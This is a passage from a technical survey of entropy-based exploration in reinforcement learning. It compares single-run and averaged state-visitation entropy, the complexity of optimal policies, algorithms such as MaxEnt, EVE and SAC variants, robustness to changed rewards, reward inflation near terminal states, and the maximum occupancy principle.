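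This example contradicts one step in the argument of Mutti and colleagues. They state that if the best history-based policy varies its action in some state, the best Markovian policy for single-run entropy has to randomize there. In the example, the best history-based policy goes right 60% of the time, but the best Markovian policy always goes right. A policy that can use the step number never needs to randomize for this objective. The expected single-run entropy is a sum over paths, and each path passes through a given state at a given step at most once. The sum is therefore linear in the action probabilities for that state and step, so it has a maximum where one action has probability 1.

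As the first table shows, randomness can still help an agent that has neither memory nor a clock, because it lets the agent choose differently when it returns to a state. The main conclusion of Mutti and colleagues also still holds. In the example, an agent with memory gains 0.36 bits over the best memoryless policy, whether or not that policy uses a clock.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, extend the comparison to discounted state visits within a single infinite run. They prove that for some objectives of this kind, policies that use the step number can outperform every policy that applies the same rule at every step, and policies that use the history can outperform both.

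The step number also matters if the agent has limited time and cannot return to some states. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) considers an agent that explores to learn how its actions affect its environment. The policy it proposes allows some actions only at certain times because, for example, the agent loses control over what happens next once it enters an absorbing state. The objective is information rather than state-visitation entropy, but the timing problem is similar, since an agent that must pass through a one-way door should first visit the states on the near side.

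### How hard the best policy is to find

Memory can improve single runs, but it makes the best policy harder to compute. With 9 states and 20 steps, there can be up to 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, sequences of states. The order of past visits doesn't affect the final entropy, so the agent only needs to track its current state and how often it has visited each state. That leaves fewer than 30 million combinations, but the number still grows exponentially if the states and steps increase together.

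Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a logical formula can be true. One step assumes that averaging the best history-based policy's actions over histories gives the best memoryless policy. In the example with the random start, this averaging gives the policy that goes right 60% of the time, which is not the best memoryless policy.

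A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion without that step. Suppose there are n states, transitions are deterministic and each run makes n state visits. The single-run entropy can reach log n only if the agent visits every state exactly once. An algorithm that finds the best policy would therefore determine whether such a route exists, which is the NP-complete Hamiltonian path problem.

Restricting the agent to deterministic Markovian policies would make the averaged objective hard to optimize too. With deterministic transitions, the agent would need a closed route that visits every state exactly once, and deciding whether one exists is also NP-complete. Randomized policies avoid this difficulty. The balance equations are linear in d(s, a) and entropy is concave, so if the transitions are known, finding the best visitation distribution is a convex optimization problem, which standard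 methods solve efficiently. The matching formula then gives the policy.

These results concern the worst case. For an open rectangular grid, anyone can write down a good route without a search.

### Agents that keep track of their visits

Mutti and colleagues tested their theory in two three-state environments, where they could compute the best history-based policy exactly. They compared it with the best memoryless policy, whose action probabilities in each state stay the same at every step, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The first environment simplified the two rooms to a middle state with one state on either side, and each run lasted nine steps. From the middle, the history-based policy sent the agent to the side it had not just come from, and it produced the best possible path every time. The memoryless policy chose a side at random and often produced a worse path.

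The second environment was River Swim, a chain where moves toward the far end often fail. Each run lasted ten steps. Both policies were equally good at reaching the far end, but only the history-based policy then evened out the visits to the other states. The agent needed only the last two states of its history in the first environment, while any window shorter than the whole run caused some loss in River Swim. Mutti and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the theory, and the environments are too small to show whether larger agents can learn such policies.

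Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, trained agents on larger problems. Their method, ηψ-Learning, records the agent's past state visits, η, and predicts the visits ψ that will follow each possible action, using a recurrent neural network that processes the visited states in order. The sum of η and ψ is a forecast of the visits over the whole run, and the agent takes the action whose forecast has the highest entropy. The resulting policy is deterministic but depends on the agent's history.

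A four-by-four grid shows why the agent has to predict future visits and not just prefer new states. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves right twice and down once. Another step right would take it to a new cell, but then it could not cover the rest of the grid without a repeat. Both neighbours of the top right corner would already have been visited, so if the agent entered the corner, it could not leave without revisiting a cell. A step left also leads to a new cell, and from there the agent can visit every remaining cell exactly once.

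Jain and colleagues compared their agent with MaxEnt, Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, which trains memoryless policies to maximize the entropy of averaged visits. They tested both on two six-state chains, a five-by-five grid, grids divided into two and four rooms, and two simulated robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. They measured entropy and coverage within single runs of 20 to 200 steps and averaged the results over five training runs. Their agent reached 20–50% higher entropy than MaxEnt, which is a large difference because entropy is logarithmic. For example, a 20% rise from 3.75 to 4.5 bits is like going from 13 evenly visited states to 23.

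In the discrete environments, the history-based agent visited every state within a single run, while MaxEnt covered only 50–60% of the states in the two-room and four-room grids. With the robot arms, the goal was to move the fingertip to as many positions as possible. The history-based agent covered close to 90% of them on both arms, compared with about 50% for MaxEnt on Reacher and 40% on Pusher.

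Jain and colleagues also gave MaxEnt a recurrent network so that it could use the history, but found no improvement. This is consistent with the matching result, because memory has no value for an objective based on averaged visits. When they pooled MaxEnt's visits over ten or more runs, it covered every state, but its pooled entropy was still lower than that of a single run of their own agent. The lack of memory cannot explain this remaining gap, since a memoryless policy that uses the step number could have matched their agent's averaged visits. MaxEnt may have needed more runs, or its training may not have found the best policy for its own objective.

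The forecast in ηψ-Learning also has a weakness in random environments, because it averages over possible futures before taking the entropy. If an action sends the agent to one of two rooms by chance and keeps it there, the forecast spreads the future visits over both rooms, although the agent will see only one. The method can therefore overrate actions with random outcomes, much as the averaged objective does. The problem does not arise when both the transitions and the policy are deterministic, because there is then only one possible future. Most of the discrete tests have deterministic transitions, but River Swim does not.

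The method was also sensitive to a setting that gives less weight to visits further from the present step. In the four-room grid, the agent completed its search reliably with only one of the four values tested. Even with that value, it missed a spot in one room and had to return to it later.

Santos and colleagues' agent plans during the run instead of following a policy trained in advance. At each step, it simulates many possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search and takes the action that leads to the best results. The search concentrates on the more promising branches. The agent stores the accumulated discounted visits rather than the full history. With enough simulations, it is guaranteed to find the best action up to a chosen planning horizon, and the error from ignoring later steps shrinks in proportion to γ raised to the length of that horizon. It outperformed the baselines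 on several tasks, including state-visitation entropy. However, the simulations require a model of the environment, so the agent has to know or learn the transitions before it can plan how to explore.

A much shorter summary of the past can be enough if the reward is computed from that summary. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes a bonus of −log p(s′) for reaching state s′, where p is a Gaussian distribution fitted to the states seen so far. The bonus depends on the past only through the Gaussian's mean and variance, so an agent that observes both has all the history it needs to predict its reward. But the agent cannot tell from them which states it has visited. If it spends equal time in the two outer rooms of a row of three, the mean lies in the middle room, so the bonus is lowest in the only room it has not explored.

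An agent that sees only part of its environment may not know which states it has visited, so it has to estimate its past and present states from its observations before it can even out its visits. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) studies state-visitation entropy in this setting.

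## Training with a state-entropy bonus instead of an action-entropy bonus

Most training methods keep no memory of past visits and add a bonus to the reward at each step. The bonus is −log π(a|s) for action entropy and −log d(s) for state-visitation entropy, where d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s, which it has to estimate. A uniform choice among four actions gives a bonus of 2 bits in any state, regardless of how often the agent has been there. A state that takes up a thousandth of the agent's time gives about 10 bits, but this bonus shrinks as the agent responds to it by visiting the state more often.

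In a small grid, the agent can estimate d by counting visits. In continuous environments, many methods measure how far each visited state lies from its nearest neighbours among the other visited states, since a large distance indicates a rarely visited region. According to Ashlag and colleagues, the error after n runs shrinks like n^(−1/2) for action entropy and like n^(−1/D) for state-visitation entropy, where D is the number of dimensions of the state. If D = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many runs for state-visitation entropy, compared with four times as many for action entropy. Researchers often reduce D by measuring entropy over a few features of the state, such as the agent's position.

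### Why no fixed reward is enough

An ordinary reward r(s) gives the objective Σ d(s)r(s), which is linear in the visitation distribution d(s). Entropy is not linear in d(s), and no fixed reward can replace it. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms at the start of each run and stays there. If it picks the left room three times in four, the entropy of its averaged visits is 0.81 bits, and the bonus −log₂ d(s) is 0.42 bits in the left room and 2 bits in the right. If these bonuses stay fixed, the best policy always picks the right room, which lowers the entropy to zero. The bonus therefore gives the direction in which to adjust the visits but not the size of the adjustment. At an even split, which maximizes entropy, the bonus is 1 bit in both rooms, so the agent could switch to always picking the left room without lowering its expected bonus.

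Entropy is a concave function of d, so the search for the best visitation distribution in the previous section is a convex problem, and any local maximum is a global one.

As a function of the policy, however, state-visitation entropy is not concave. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state environment in which two successive left-or-right choices lead to three end states, and the middle one can be reached by two routes. The following policies illustrate the problem:

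- The first goes right at the start with probability 1/3. Its second choice is right half the time if the first was left, and always right otherwise.
- The second goes right at the start with probability 2/3. Its second choice is always left if the first was left, and right half the time otherwise.

Each policy reaches the three end states equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.585 bits. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and the entropy drops to 1.56 bits. If the agent instead flips a coin before each run and follows one of the two policies throughout, the end states remain equally likely, because this averages the policies' visitation distributions.

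### Estimate, reward, plan and mix

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, MaxEnt, uses this kind of mixture. It starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at that estimate, which is −log d(s) up to a constant. A small number added inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite for unvisited states.
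3. Use a standard planning or reinforcement-learning method to find a policy that maximizes this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of all older policies by 1 − η.

At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end.

The small weight prevents the overshoot in the two-room example. Suppose the first policy always picks the left room and η = 0.1. The algorithm then adds policies that pick the right room, and the left room's share of visits falls to 90%, 81%, 73% and so on. After seven rounds it is 48%, so the next policy picks the left room and the share rises to 53%. From then on it stays close to one half. A smaller η would keep it closer but take more rounds to get there.

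The fixed rewards also give a stopping rule. For any distributions d and d′, the average of −log d(s) under d′ is at least the entropy of d′. The highest average reward that the planner can find in step 3 is therefore an upper limit on the attainable state-visitation entropy. Training can stop when the mixture's entropy is close to that limit, because further training could increase it only slightly.

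Hazan and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within ε of the maximum. For 100 states and an error of 0.1 nats, their guarantee requires about 25 million rounds, each with its own planning problem. Much of that number comes from the logarithm, whose slope changes very quickly near zero. For objectives whose slope changes slowly, the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than 1/ε and does not depend directly on the number of states.

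In their experiments, far fewer rounds gave useful results. They tested the algorithm on two small control problems, MountainCar and Pendulum, and on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They divided the states of the first two into grids of 90 and 64 cells. On both, the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds, and the entropy of its visits rose steadily. On Ant, averaged over 20 executions, larger mixtures reached more distinct positions in the same number of steps. They plotted the results beside those of an agent that chose its actions at random.

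Ant also shows how rough the estimate of d can be. Its state has 29 dimensions, which Hazan and colleagues compressed to seven and divided into about 194 million cells. Each estimate used only 100,000 steps, so nearly all cells had no visits. For training, they replaced the entropy with a related measure of evenness that penalizes neglected states more heavily. Its reward is proportional to 1/d(s), which rises faster than −log d(s) as visits become rare. They used soft actor-critic to maximize these rewards on Ant, so the experiment used action entropy to increase the spread of visited states.

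### EVE and the weight of action entropy

MaxEnt has to run the current policy in every round to collect new rollouts. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni avoid this with EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), which computes the policy from the transition probabilities. EVE maximizes long-run state-action entropy in environments with deterministic transitions.

Here the reward for a state-action pair is −log d(s, a), where d is the policy's visitation distribution. EVE also penalizes deviation from a reference policy π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. With this penalty, the optimal policy and its visitation distribution can be computed from the two leading eigenvectors of a matrix, u and v, much as in the maximal entropy random walk. The distribution is d(s, a) = u(s, a)v(s, a), where u depends on what can follow the pair and v depends on what leads to it.

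The reward depends on the eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors depend on the reward. Adamczyk and his co-authors substitute −log(uv) for the reward and eliminate v, which leaves an equation for u alone. When the penalty has weight 1, the equation is

u(s, a)² = Σ π₀(a′|s′)u(s′, a′) / [ π₀(a|s) Σ 1/u(s̄, ā) ].

Action a leads from s to s′, and the first sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The second sum runs over all pairs (s̄, ā) that lead to s. EVE starts with arbitrary positive numbers and applies the equation repeatedly. This process provably converges to a single solution, up to scale. The policy then gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a|s)u(s, a).

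The penalty biases the answer. If π₀ is uniform and every state has k actions, the average penalty is log k minus the average action entropy. Subtracting it from the state-action entropy leaves, up to a constant,

H(S) + 2H(A|S).

Action entropy therefore counts twice. More generally, a penalty of weight w gives H(S) + (1 + w)H(A|S).

EVE removes the bias by using each round's new policy as the reference for the next round. The old policy has zero penalty relative to itself, so the new policy's entropy minus its penalty must be at least the old policy's entropy. Entropy therefore cannot fall from one round to the next. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty is zero.

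The ten-state chain with resets from an earlier section shows the size of the bias. The two middle rows of the table give the exact solutions to the relevant optimization problems.

| Policy in the reset chain | Action entropy (bits) | State-visitation entropy (bits) | State-action entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| EVE's first round, with action entropy counted twice | 0.82 | 2.95 | 3.78 |
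| Highest state-action entropy | 0.69 | 3.15 | 3.84 |
| Always advance | 0.00 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Removing the penalty raises state-visitation entropy by 0.2 bits, but it remains 0.17 bits below the maximum because the objective still rewards action entropy. An agent that maximizes state-action entropy sometimes resets the chain just because resetting is an available action.

Adamczyk and his co-authors tested EVE in grid worlds, including one where a step off a cliff returns the agent to its start. They compared it with MaxEnt and with several methods that repeatedly estimate −log d(s, a) from the current policy. The repeated estimates made some of these methods oscillate, so the researchers mixed successive rewards gradually and tuned the mixing rate for each baseline. EVE still reached a higher entropy in fewer updates, averaged over five starting points.

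EVE's state-action entropy reportedly came close to its upper limit, the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, even though its policy was far from uniform because the agent had to avoid the cliff. This is possible only because EVE did not reach the limit exactly, since a policy that does must use all actions equally often in every state. In the reset chain, for example, the limit is 4.32 bits, but the highest attainable entropy is 3.84 bits.

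EVE had the full transition matrix in these tests, so its advantage is in computation. The tests do not show that an agent can explore an unknown environment with less experience. Without the matrix, an agent would have to learn a model of the transitions, including which state-action pairs lead into each state.

### Learning from stored experience

SAC can reuse experience from earlier policies, but methods based on visitation frequencies usually need fresh runs. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, change the state-entropy bonus so that an agent can learn it from stored experience. Instead of one distribution over all visits, they use q(x|s, a), the discounted distribution of future states x after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

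q(x|s, a) = (1 − γ)P(x|s, a) + γE[ q(x|s′, a′) ].

The equation has the same form as the one for Q-values, so a critic-like model can learn q from individual stored transitions. The agent then receives a bonus for actions that spread out its future state visits.

The experiments compared the new method with SAC and with a method that rewards the usual state-visitation entropy. They used Minigrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or stand still. When the agents received no reward other than their bonuses, the usual state-entropy method spread its visits over grid positions most evenly in most environments, and the new method came close. SAC performed poorly, which is unsurprising because only one of the four actions changes the agent's position.

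The two state-based methods had similar entropies, but the new method was often much more likely to reach the goal. Bolland and colleagues suggest that it covers more positions within each run. The averaged entropy may not show this difference, as the previous section's comparison with single-run entropy showed.

When Bolland and colleagues added the task reward, the new method always performed at least as well as SAC. The two performed equally in a four-room grid, but SAC rarely or never reached the goal in the largest grids with a single narrow passage. These results come from 15 runs per method in small environments. The new method became unstable when γ was close to 1, and its model depended partly on older policies because it was trained without the usual correction for old data.

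### Robustness to changed rewards

Besides exploration, another reason to add an entropy bonus is robustness to changes between training and use, which Ashlag and colleagues study. They consider an adversary who sees the policy and then lowers the rewards within a budget ε. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return plus an entropy bonus, up to a constant. The type of entropy determines which changes the adversary can make.

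Let Δ(s) be the average amount by which the adversary lowers the policy's reward in state s, and Δ(s, a) the amount for a single action. With n states, k actions and bonus weight α, the two sets of allowed changes are

state entropy: α log[ (1/n) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α) ] ≤ ε;

action entropy: Σ d(s) α log[ (1/k) Σ exp(Δ(s, a)/α) ] ≤ ε.

The first formula sums over states. The second sums over the actions in each state and then averages over the agent's visits.

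The adversary does the most damage under the first constraint by lowering the reward in state s by ε + α log(n d(s)), so the reward falls most in the states the agent visits most. The agent's average loss per step is ε + α(log n − H(S)). With 100 states, ε = 0.1, α = 1 and natural logarithms, an agent that visits all states equally loses 0.1 per step, while one that spends 90% of its time in one state and divides the rest evenly among the others loses 3.9.

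Under the second constraint, the worst reduction is ε + α log(k π(a|s)), which depends on the action's probability, not on where the agent spends its time. Ashlag and colleagues conclude that action entropy protects against an adversary with local information about each state, while state entropy protects against one who knows the agent's overall pattern of visits.

The bonus weight α determines how much the adversary can concentrate its reductions in a few states. As α approaches zero, the first constraint limits the reduction in every state to ε. As α grows without bound, it limits only the average reduction over the n states. In that limit, the adversary in the 100-state example could take the full 10 from a single state. At α = 1, it could take at most 2.4 from a single state while leaving the others unchanged.

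### Blocked routes and scattered obstacles

Ashlag and colleagues also trained agents with no bonus, an action-entropy bonus or a state-entropy bonus, and then changed the environment. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also received some action entropy to keep training stable, so the comparison shows what state entropy adds, not what it does alone. The researchers used the largest bonus of each type that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents per method from different random seeds and tested each for 200 episodes.

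In the first test, the agents learned to cross an empty grid from the top left corner to the goal at the bottom right. The researchers then made one of three changes:

- A large wall blocked part of the grid. Agents with the state bonus succeeded significantly more often than the other two groups.
- Small obstacles were scattered over the whole grid. Both bonuses helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage.
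- The goal moved to a random position. Action entropy helped, but adding state entropy helped more, particularly when the new goal was far from the old one.

The second test used the Pusher robot arm, which pushes a puck to a target. An episode succeeded if the puck ended within 0.1 units of the target. When a wall blocked the usual path, the agents trained with the state-entropy bonus again did much better. Their success with the wall rose as the bonus increased, then levelled off.

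These results fit the explanation that an agent trained with a state-entropy bonus learns several routes, while one trained with an action-entropy bonus learns small variations on one route. Knowing several routes helps if a wall blocks one of them, but small variations may be enough to get around scattered obstacles.

The benefit depended on how many rollouts the agents used for each estimate of state entropy. With only four, state entropy lost its clear advantage over action entropy in the blocked Pusher task. Performance in the original task hardly changed, so testing only on that task would not reveal the problem.

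Another reason, besides poor estimates, is that an estimate from a single run rewards variety within that run, not between runs. In an example from Ashlag and colleagues, an agent on a two-by-six grid can maximize the estimate by always following the longest route to the goal. It visits many cells but learns only one route, so a single obstacle can stop it.

The walls and obstacles changed the transitions, whereas the exact result above applies to changed rewards. For changed transitions, Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return with state entropy, and the same argument gives a weaker bound when they add action entropy. They also prove that, in general, neither bonus can equal the worst-case loss from changed transitions. The proof considers a task that gives the same reward in every state. Changed transitions cannot affect the return there, so the loss is zero, and a bonus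 equal to the loss would also have to be zero. Because an entropy bonus does not depend on the reward, it would then have to be zero for every task.

This does not rule out the gains they measured with walls, but it means their theory does not guarantee similar gains elsewhere. An entropy bonus can also make an agent's worst runs much worse. For any bonus weight, they construct an environment where the average return over a chosen share of the worst runs falls by an arbitrarily large amount. Neither action entropy nor state entropy accounts for the risk of an unusual route.

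### Precise actions and misleading values

In Ashlag and colleagues' tests, the bonus was small enough to barely affect the original task. But when a task requires very precise actions, an action-entropy reward can cause failure even if the environment doesn't change. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* shows this with the toy problem from the first section, in which SAC favors a bad state with many equivalent actions over a good state that requires precision.

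The good state gives a reward of 1 if the action falls in a band that covers a tenth of the range, and −20 otherwise. The bad state always gives −1. With a bonus weight of α = 1, the value of leading to the good state is −0.603, and the value of leading to the bad state is −0.304. A policy that followed the exponential rule would choose the bad state 57% of the time. SAC chose it almost always, because its policy was restricted to a single bell-shaped distribution, which it centred on the wrong half of the range. The good state has the higher value when α is below about 0.87.

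The same paper proves that a similar trap can exist for any bonus weight. Any environment with continuous actions can be extended with states that leave the best policy for the task unchanged but make the worst policy optimal for reward plus action entropy. More training would not help, because the agent would already be maximizing its objective. The theorem shows that such environments exist but not how common they are.

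Zhang, Chang and Gao looked for the effect in more realistic tasks by comparing SAC with PPO, a widely used algorithm that has no entropy reward in this comparison, using five random seeds. SAC did worse in three tasks with complex dynamics: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor with four separately controlled rotors, and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, walking round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop.

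To find out whether entropy caused the failures, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* compares the values of two critics trained on the same SAC experience, one with the entropy reward and one without. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the critic without entropy gave high values only to a small range of actions that would steer it back. The critic with entropy favoured an action that took it further off the track, toward states where the policy was more random. The quadrotor showed the same pattern, with too little thrust to stay on its path.

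They then changed SAC to ignore the entropy reward wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. The modified agent steered and braked back onto the track, and the quadrotor rose toward its path. This result is better evidence than the comparison with PPO, which differs from SAC in many other ways. Automatically tuning a single α for all states helped in only some of the difficult tasks, and SAC still did not outperform PPO on them.

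The distorted values also explain some of SAC's successes. The hopping robot leaned forward even though the critic without entropy assigned a higher value to a more stable pose, and this risky move eventually led to higher rewards. SAC also found a way round the wall where PPO got stuck.

None of these agents received a state-entropy bonus, so the experiments do not show that one would have done better. A state-entropy bonus would not reward the vehicle for being in states where its actions are random, but it could reward the vehicle for visiting unfamiliar places off the track.

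### What speaks for action entropy

Despite these problems, action entropy is easy to calculate and, according to earlier work that Bolland and colleagues cite, makes the training objective smoother. Hazan and colleagues used it inside their planner, and Ashlag and colleagues kept it in their state-entropy agents for stability. A state-entropy bonus can therefore supplement action entropy instead of replacing it.

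As the first section noted, action entropy may draw the agent to unfamiliar states, where an undertrained policy is often almost random. *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Sung, 2021) instead guides the agent toward low-entropy states and then increases the entropy of its actions there. SAC raises the entropy of its policy in the states it visits, so low entropy in a state may mean that training has neglected it. The method also separates exploration from the pursuit of task reward. Han and Sung report large performance gains over existing algorithms, and *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* lists their method among those that have outperformed most methods without entropy on standard benchmarks.

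The two arguments make opposite assumptions about unfamiliar states. If a network starts with nearly uniform action probabilities and training on the task concentrates them, high action entropy indicates a lack of training. If it starts with a narrow distribution and the entropy bonus widens it, low action entropy indicates a lack of training. Either signal can persist after the agent knows a state well, because action entropy can stay high in a state with several equally good exits and is always zero in a state with only one. The bonus −log d(s) avoids this ambiguity because it falls as the state's share of the agent's visits rises, provided that the agent can estimate that share.

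## Terminal states and the reward for staying active

An entropy reward can also affect whether an agent seeks or avoids the end of its episode. In a task with an ending, training assigns a value of zero to everything after the last step, so the agent is rewarded for action entropy only until the episode ends. If the entropy is positive, the agent gains reward from an extra step even when it does nothing useful with it. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation.

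Suppose an agent can continue forever with a task reward of r and an action entropy of H at each step. Continuing is worth (r + αH)/(1 − γ), and ending at once is worth zero. The agent does better by continuing whenever αH is larger than −r, even if r is negative. From here on, entropies are in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

### A chain that the agent does not finish

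Yu and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a chain of five states, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in state 0, and the episode ends when it reaches state 4. Every step before the end gives a reward of −0.05, so the best policy for the task is to go right four times. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent moves left if it is below 0.8 and right otherwise. A uniformly random action therefore goes right one time in ten.

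A uniform choice over a range of width 2 has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. With α = 0.2, the entropy reward is about 0.14 per step, so a step with a penalty of 0.05 has a net reward of about 0.09. At γ = 0.99, staying in the chain indefinitely gives a discounted return of about 9.

The agent also loses reward on the way to the terminal state. To go right reliably, it has to pick numbers from a range of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most log 0.2, or −1.61. Each such step loses 0.32 in entropy reward as well as the 0.05, or about 1.5 over the four steps. An agent that avoids the end by picking uniformly among the numbers that mean left still gains 0.07 per step.

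With α fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly ever reached the terminal state, and its value estimates kept rising. With automatic tuning of α, it eventually reached it every time but took longer to learn, because the incentive to stay active disappears only when αH falls below 0.05. A smaller α at the start would reduce this delay but also weaken exploration.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies, and both solved the chain. SACLite removes the entropy reward and keeps entropy only in the actor's update. SACZero subtracts a moving average from the entropy reward, so only steps more random than average get a bonus.

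The same problem appeared with a simulated two-legged robot. It could earn 300 by walking to a distant goal, and a fall ended the episode with a penalty of 100. After about a million training steps, most SAC episodes lasted until the time limit of 1,600 steps. In one failure, the robot did the splits on the ground and stayed there, collecting entropy reward without moving forward. The entropy reward faded at about 1.2 million training steps, but the behaviour continued at two million. The penalty for falling also gives the robot a reason to stay put, but the entropy reward is the likelier cause, because robots trained with SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and soon abandoned this behaviour.

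On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero still did worse than SACLite, so the entropy reward can hurt performance even when its average is zero. But inflation does not always cause problems. Three of the four standard locomotion tasks in the study also end when the robot falls, and all three versions of SAC performed almost equally well on them. One possible reason for the difference is that the walking robot's task reward was small, at most 300 over as many as 1,600 steps.

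When Yu and colleagues removed the ending from the chain and let the agent stay in state 4 at no cost, all three versions learned equally well. A constant bonus in every state does not change which policy is best if no policy can end the episode. But SAC also did worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks without endings, which inflation cannot explain. The changing size of the bonus may make values harder to learn, or the bonus may distract the agent from the task.

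### Negative entropy and early endings

Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and the incentive then reverses. A uniform choice over a range of width 0.5 has an entropy of log 0.5, or about −0.69. With α = 0.2, each step adds an entropy reward of about −0.14, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode. Yu and colleagues note that such an agent tends to end the task too early when the best policy would be to stay alive.

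The sign of the entropy depends on the units used for actions. If a programmer describes a motor's torque by a number from −0.25 to 0.25 instead of −1 to 1, the motor works as before, but the entropy of a uniform choice falls from 0.69 to −0.69. This shift can turn an agent that avoids ending the episode into one that seeks to end it, though it wouldn't change the best policy if episodes never ended.

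The sign of the entropy term can also change during training. SAC tunes α so that the policy's entropy approaches a target, and the targets in these experiments were negative. For the walking robot, the target was about −1.6 per action dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform choice over a tenth of the range from −1 to 1. A policy at its target would therefore receive a small penalty for every live step, while an untrained, nearly uniform policy receives a bonus. With a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, so this reversal cannot occur.

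### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat the incentive to stay alive as a desirable property. Their maximum occupancy principle gives an agent no task reward at all. The agent maximizes

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where α weights the entropy of its actions and β weights the randomness of the transitions. With β = 0, this is the SAC objective without a task reward. Food and safety matter to such an agent only because they allow it to continue acting.

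They also prove that entropy is the only measure of path occupancy that meets three conditions. The gain C(p) from a transition of probability p must fall as p rises and have a continuous slope, and the expected gain from a two-step path must equal the sum of the expected gains from its two steps.

Two certain steps in a row give C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) = 0. Now suppose the agent reaches a state with probability t and moves from there to one of n equally likely successors. Each of these paths has probability t/n, so the additivity condition gives

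C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n).

Differentiating with respect to t and multiplying by t gives (t/n)C′(t/n) = tC′(t). So xC′(x) stays the same when x is divided by a whole number, or multiplied by a whole number if the result is below 1. Combining these steps can bring x arbitrarily close to any number between 0 and 1, so by continuity xC′(x) is a constant, −k. Therefore C(p) = −k log p, and the average gain is k times the entropy.

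The theorem's conditions make the gain depend only on the probability of the transition. This excludes state-visitation entropy, because −log d(s) depends on how often the agent visits the state overall, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer path entropy over it. The proof also treats an action and the resulting state as a single transition, which corresponds to equal weights α and β. Separate weights are an extension, and the main experiments use β = 0. In deterministic environments, the choice of β makes no difference.

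### Four rooms with food

The main grid experiment has four rooms of 25 cells each, joined by narrow openings, with food in one corner of every room. The agent has nine actions in open space, including standing still, and fewer near a wall. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the agent can store up to 100. If its energy reaches zero, it can only stand still from then on. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the optimal policy for action entropy alone, with γ = 0.99.

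In episodes of 50,000 steps, this agent entered all four rooms and visited every cell, unless each visit to the food restored very little energy. An agent that picked uniformly among its available actions starved before visiting much of the arena.

The earlier finding that the uniform policy maximizes action entropy assumes that every state has the same number of actions. It doesn't apply here because a dead agent has only one action. Death removes all future action entropy, so the agent gives up some randomness now to avoid dying.

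The soft Bellman equation shows how strong the effect is. If only one of nine actions keeps the agent alive, and the state it leads to has value V, the agent picks that action with probability exp(γV)/(exp(γV) + 8). With γ = 0.99 and nine actions available at every step, V could be as high as log 9/(1 − γ), or about 220. Even at V = 10, the agent picks the safe action 99.96% of the time. In the experiment, the agent likewise headed for food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. With a larger energy store, it ate less often and wandered more.

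The comparison with the random walker mainly shows the value of survival. A random walker that could not die would very probably also visit all 104 cells, including the openings, within 50,000 steps. A more informative comparison is with an agent that received a reward of 1 for each live step and took a random action 45% of the time, which gave it about the same lifespan. This agent stayed near one food source most of the time, though a tiny extra reward for reaching food may have contributed to this preference. The experiment measured how many cells each agent reached at least once, not how close its state-visitation entropy came to the maximum.

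The agent in the grid had full knowledge of its environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn how to survive, using SAC and no task reward. An episode ended if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay upright and walk around, and sometimes to jump and spin. Its average lifespan was similar to that of robots that received a reward of 1 for each live step, but it travelled further.

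This behaviour depends on the scale of the actions. If the researchers had expressed each motor's torque on a range less than one unit wide, action entropy would always have been negative. Because the value after a fall is zero, the robot would then have done best to fall as soon as possible.

### Noise and hidden food

When β is positive, the agent also earns reward for the entropy of random transitions. In one version of the four-room experiment, every action in one of the rooms moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent spent more time in that room as β increased, but less as γ increased, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the risk of being unable to reach food. A reward for transition noise therefore need not trap an agent in a noisy place if staying there threatens its survival.

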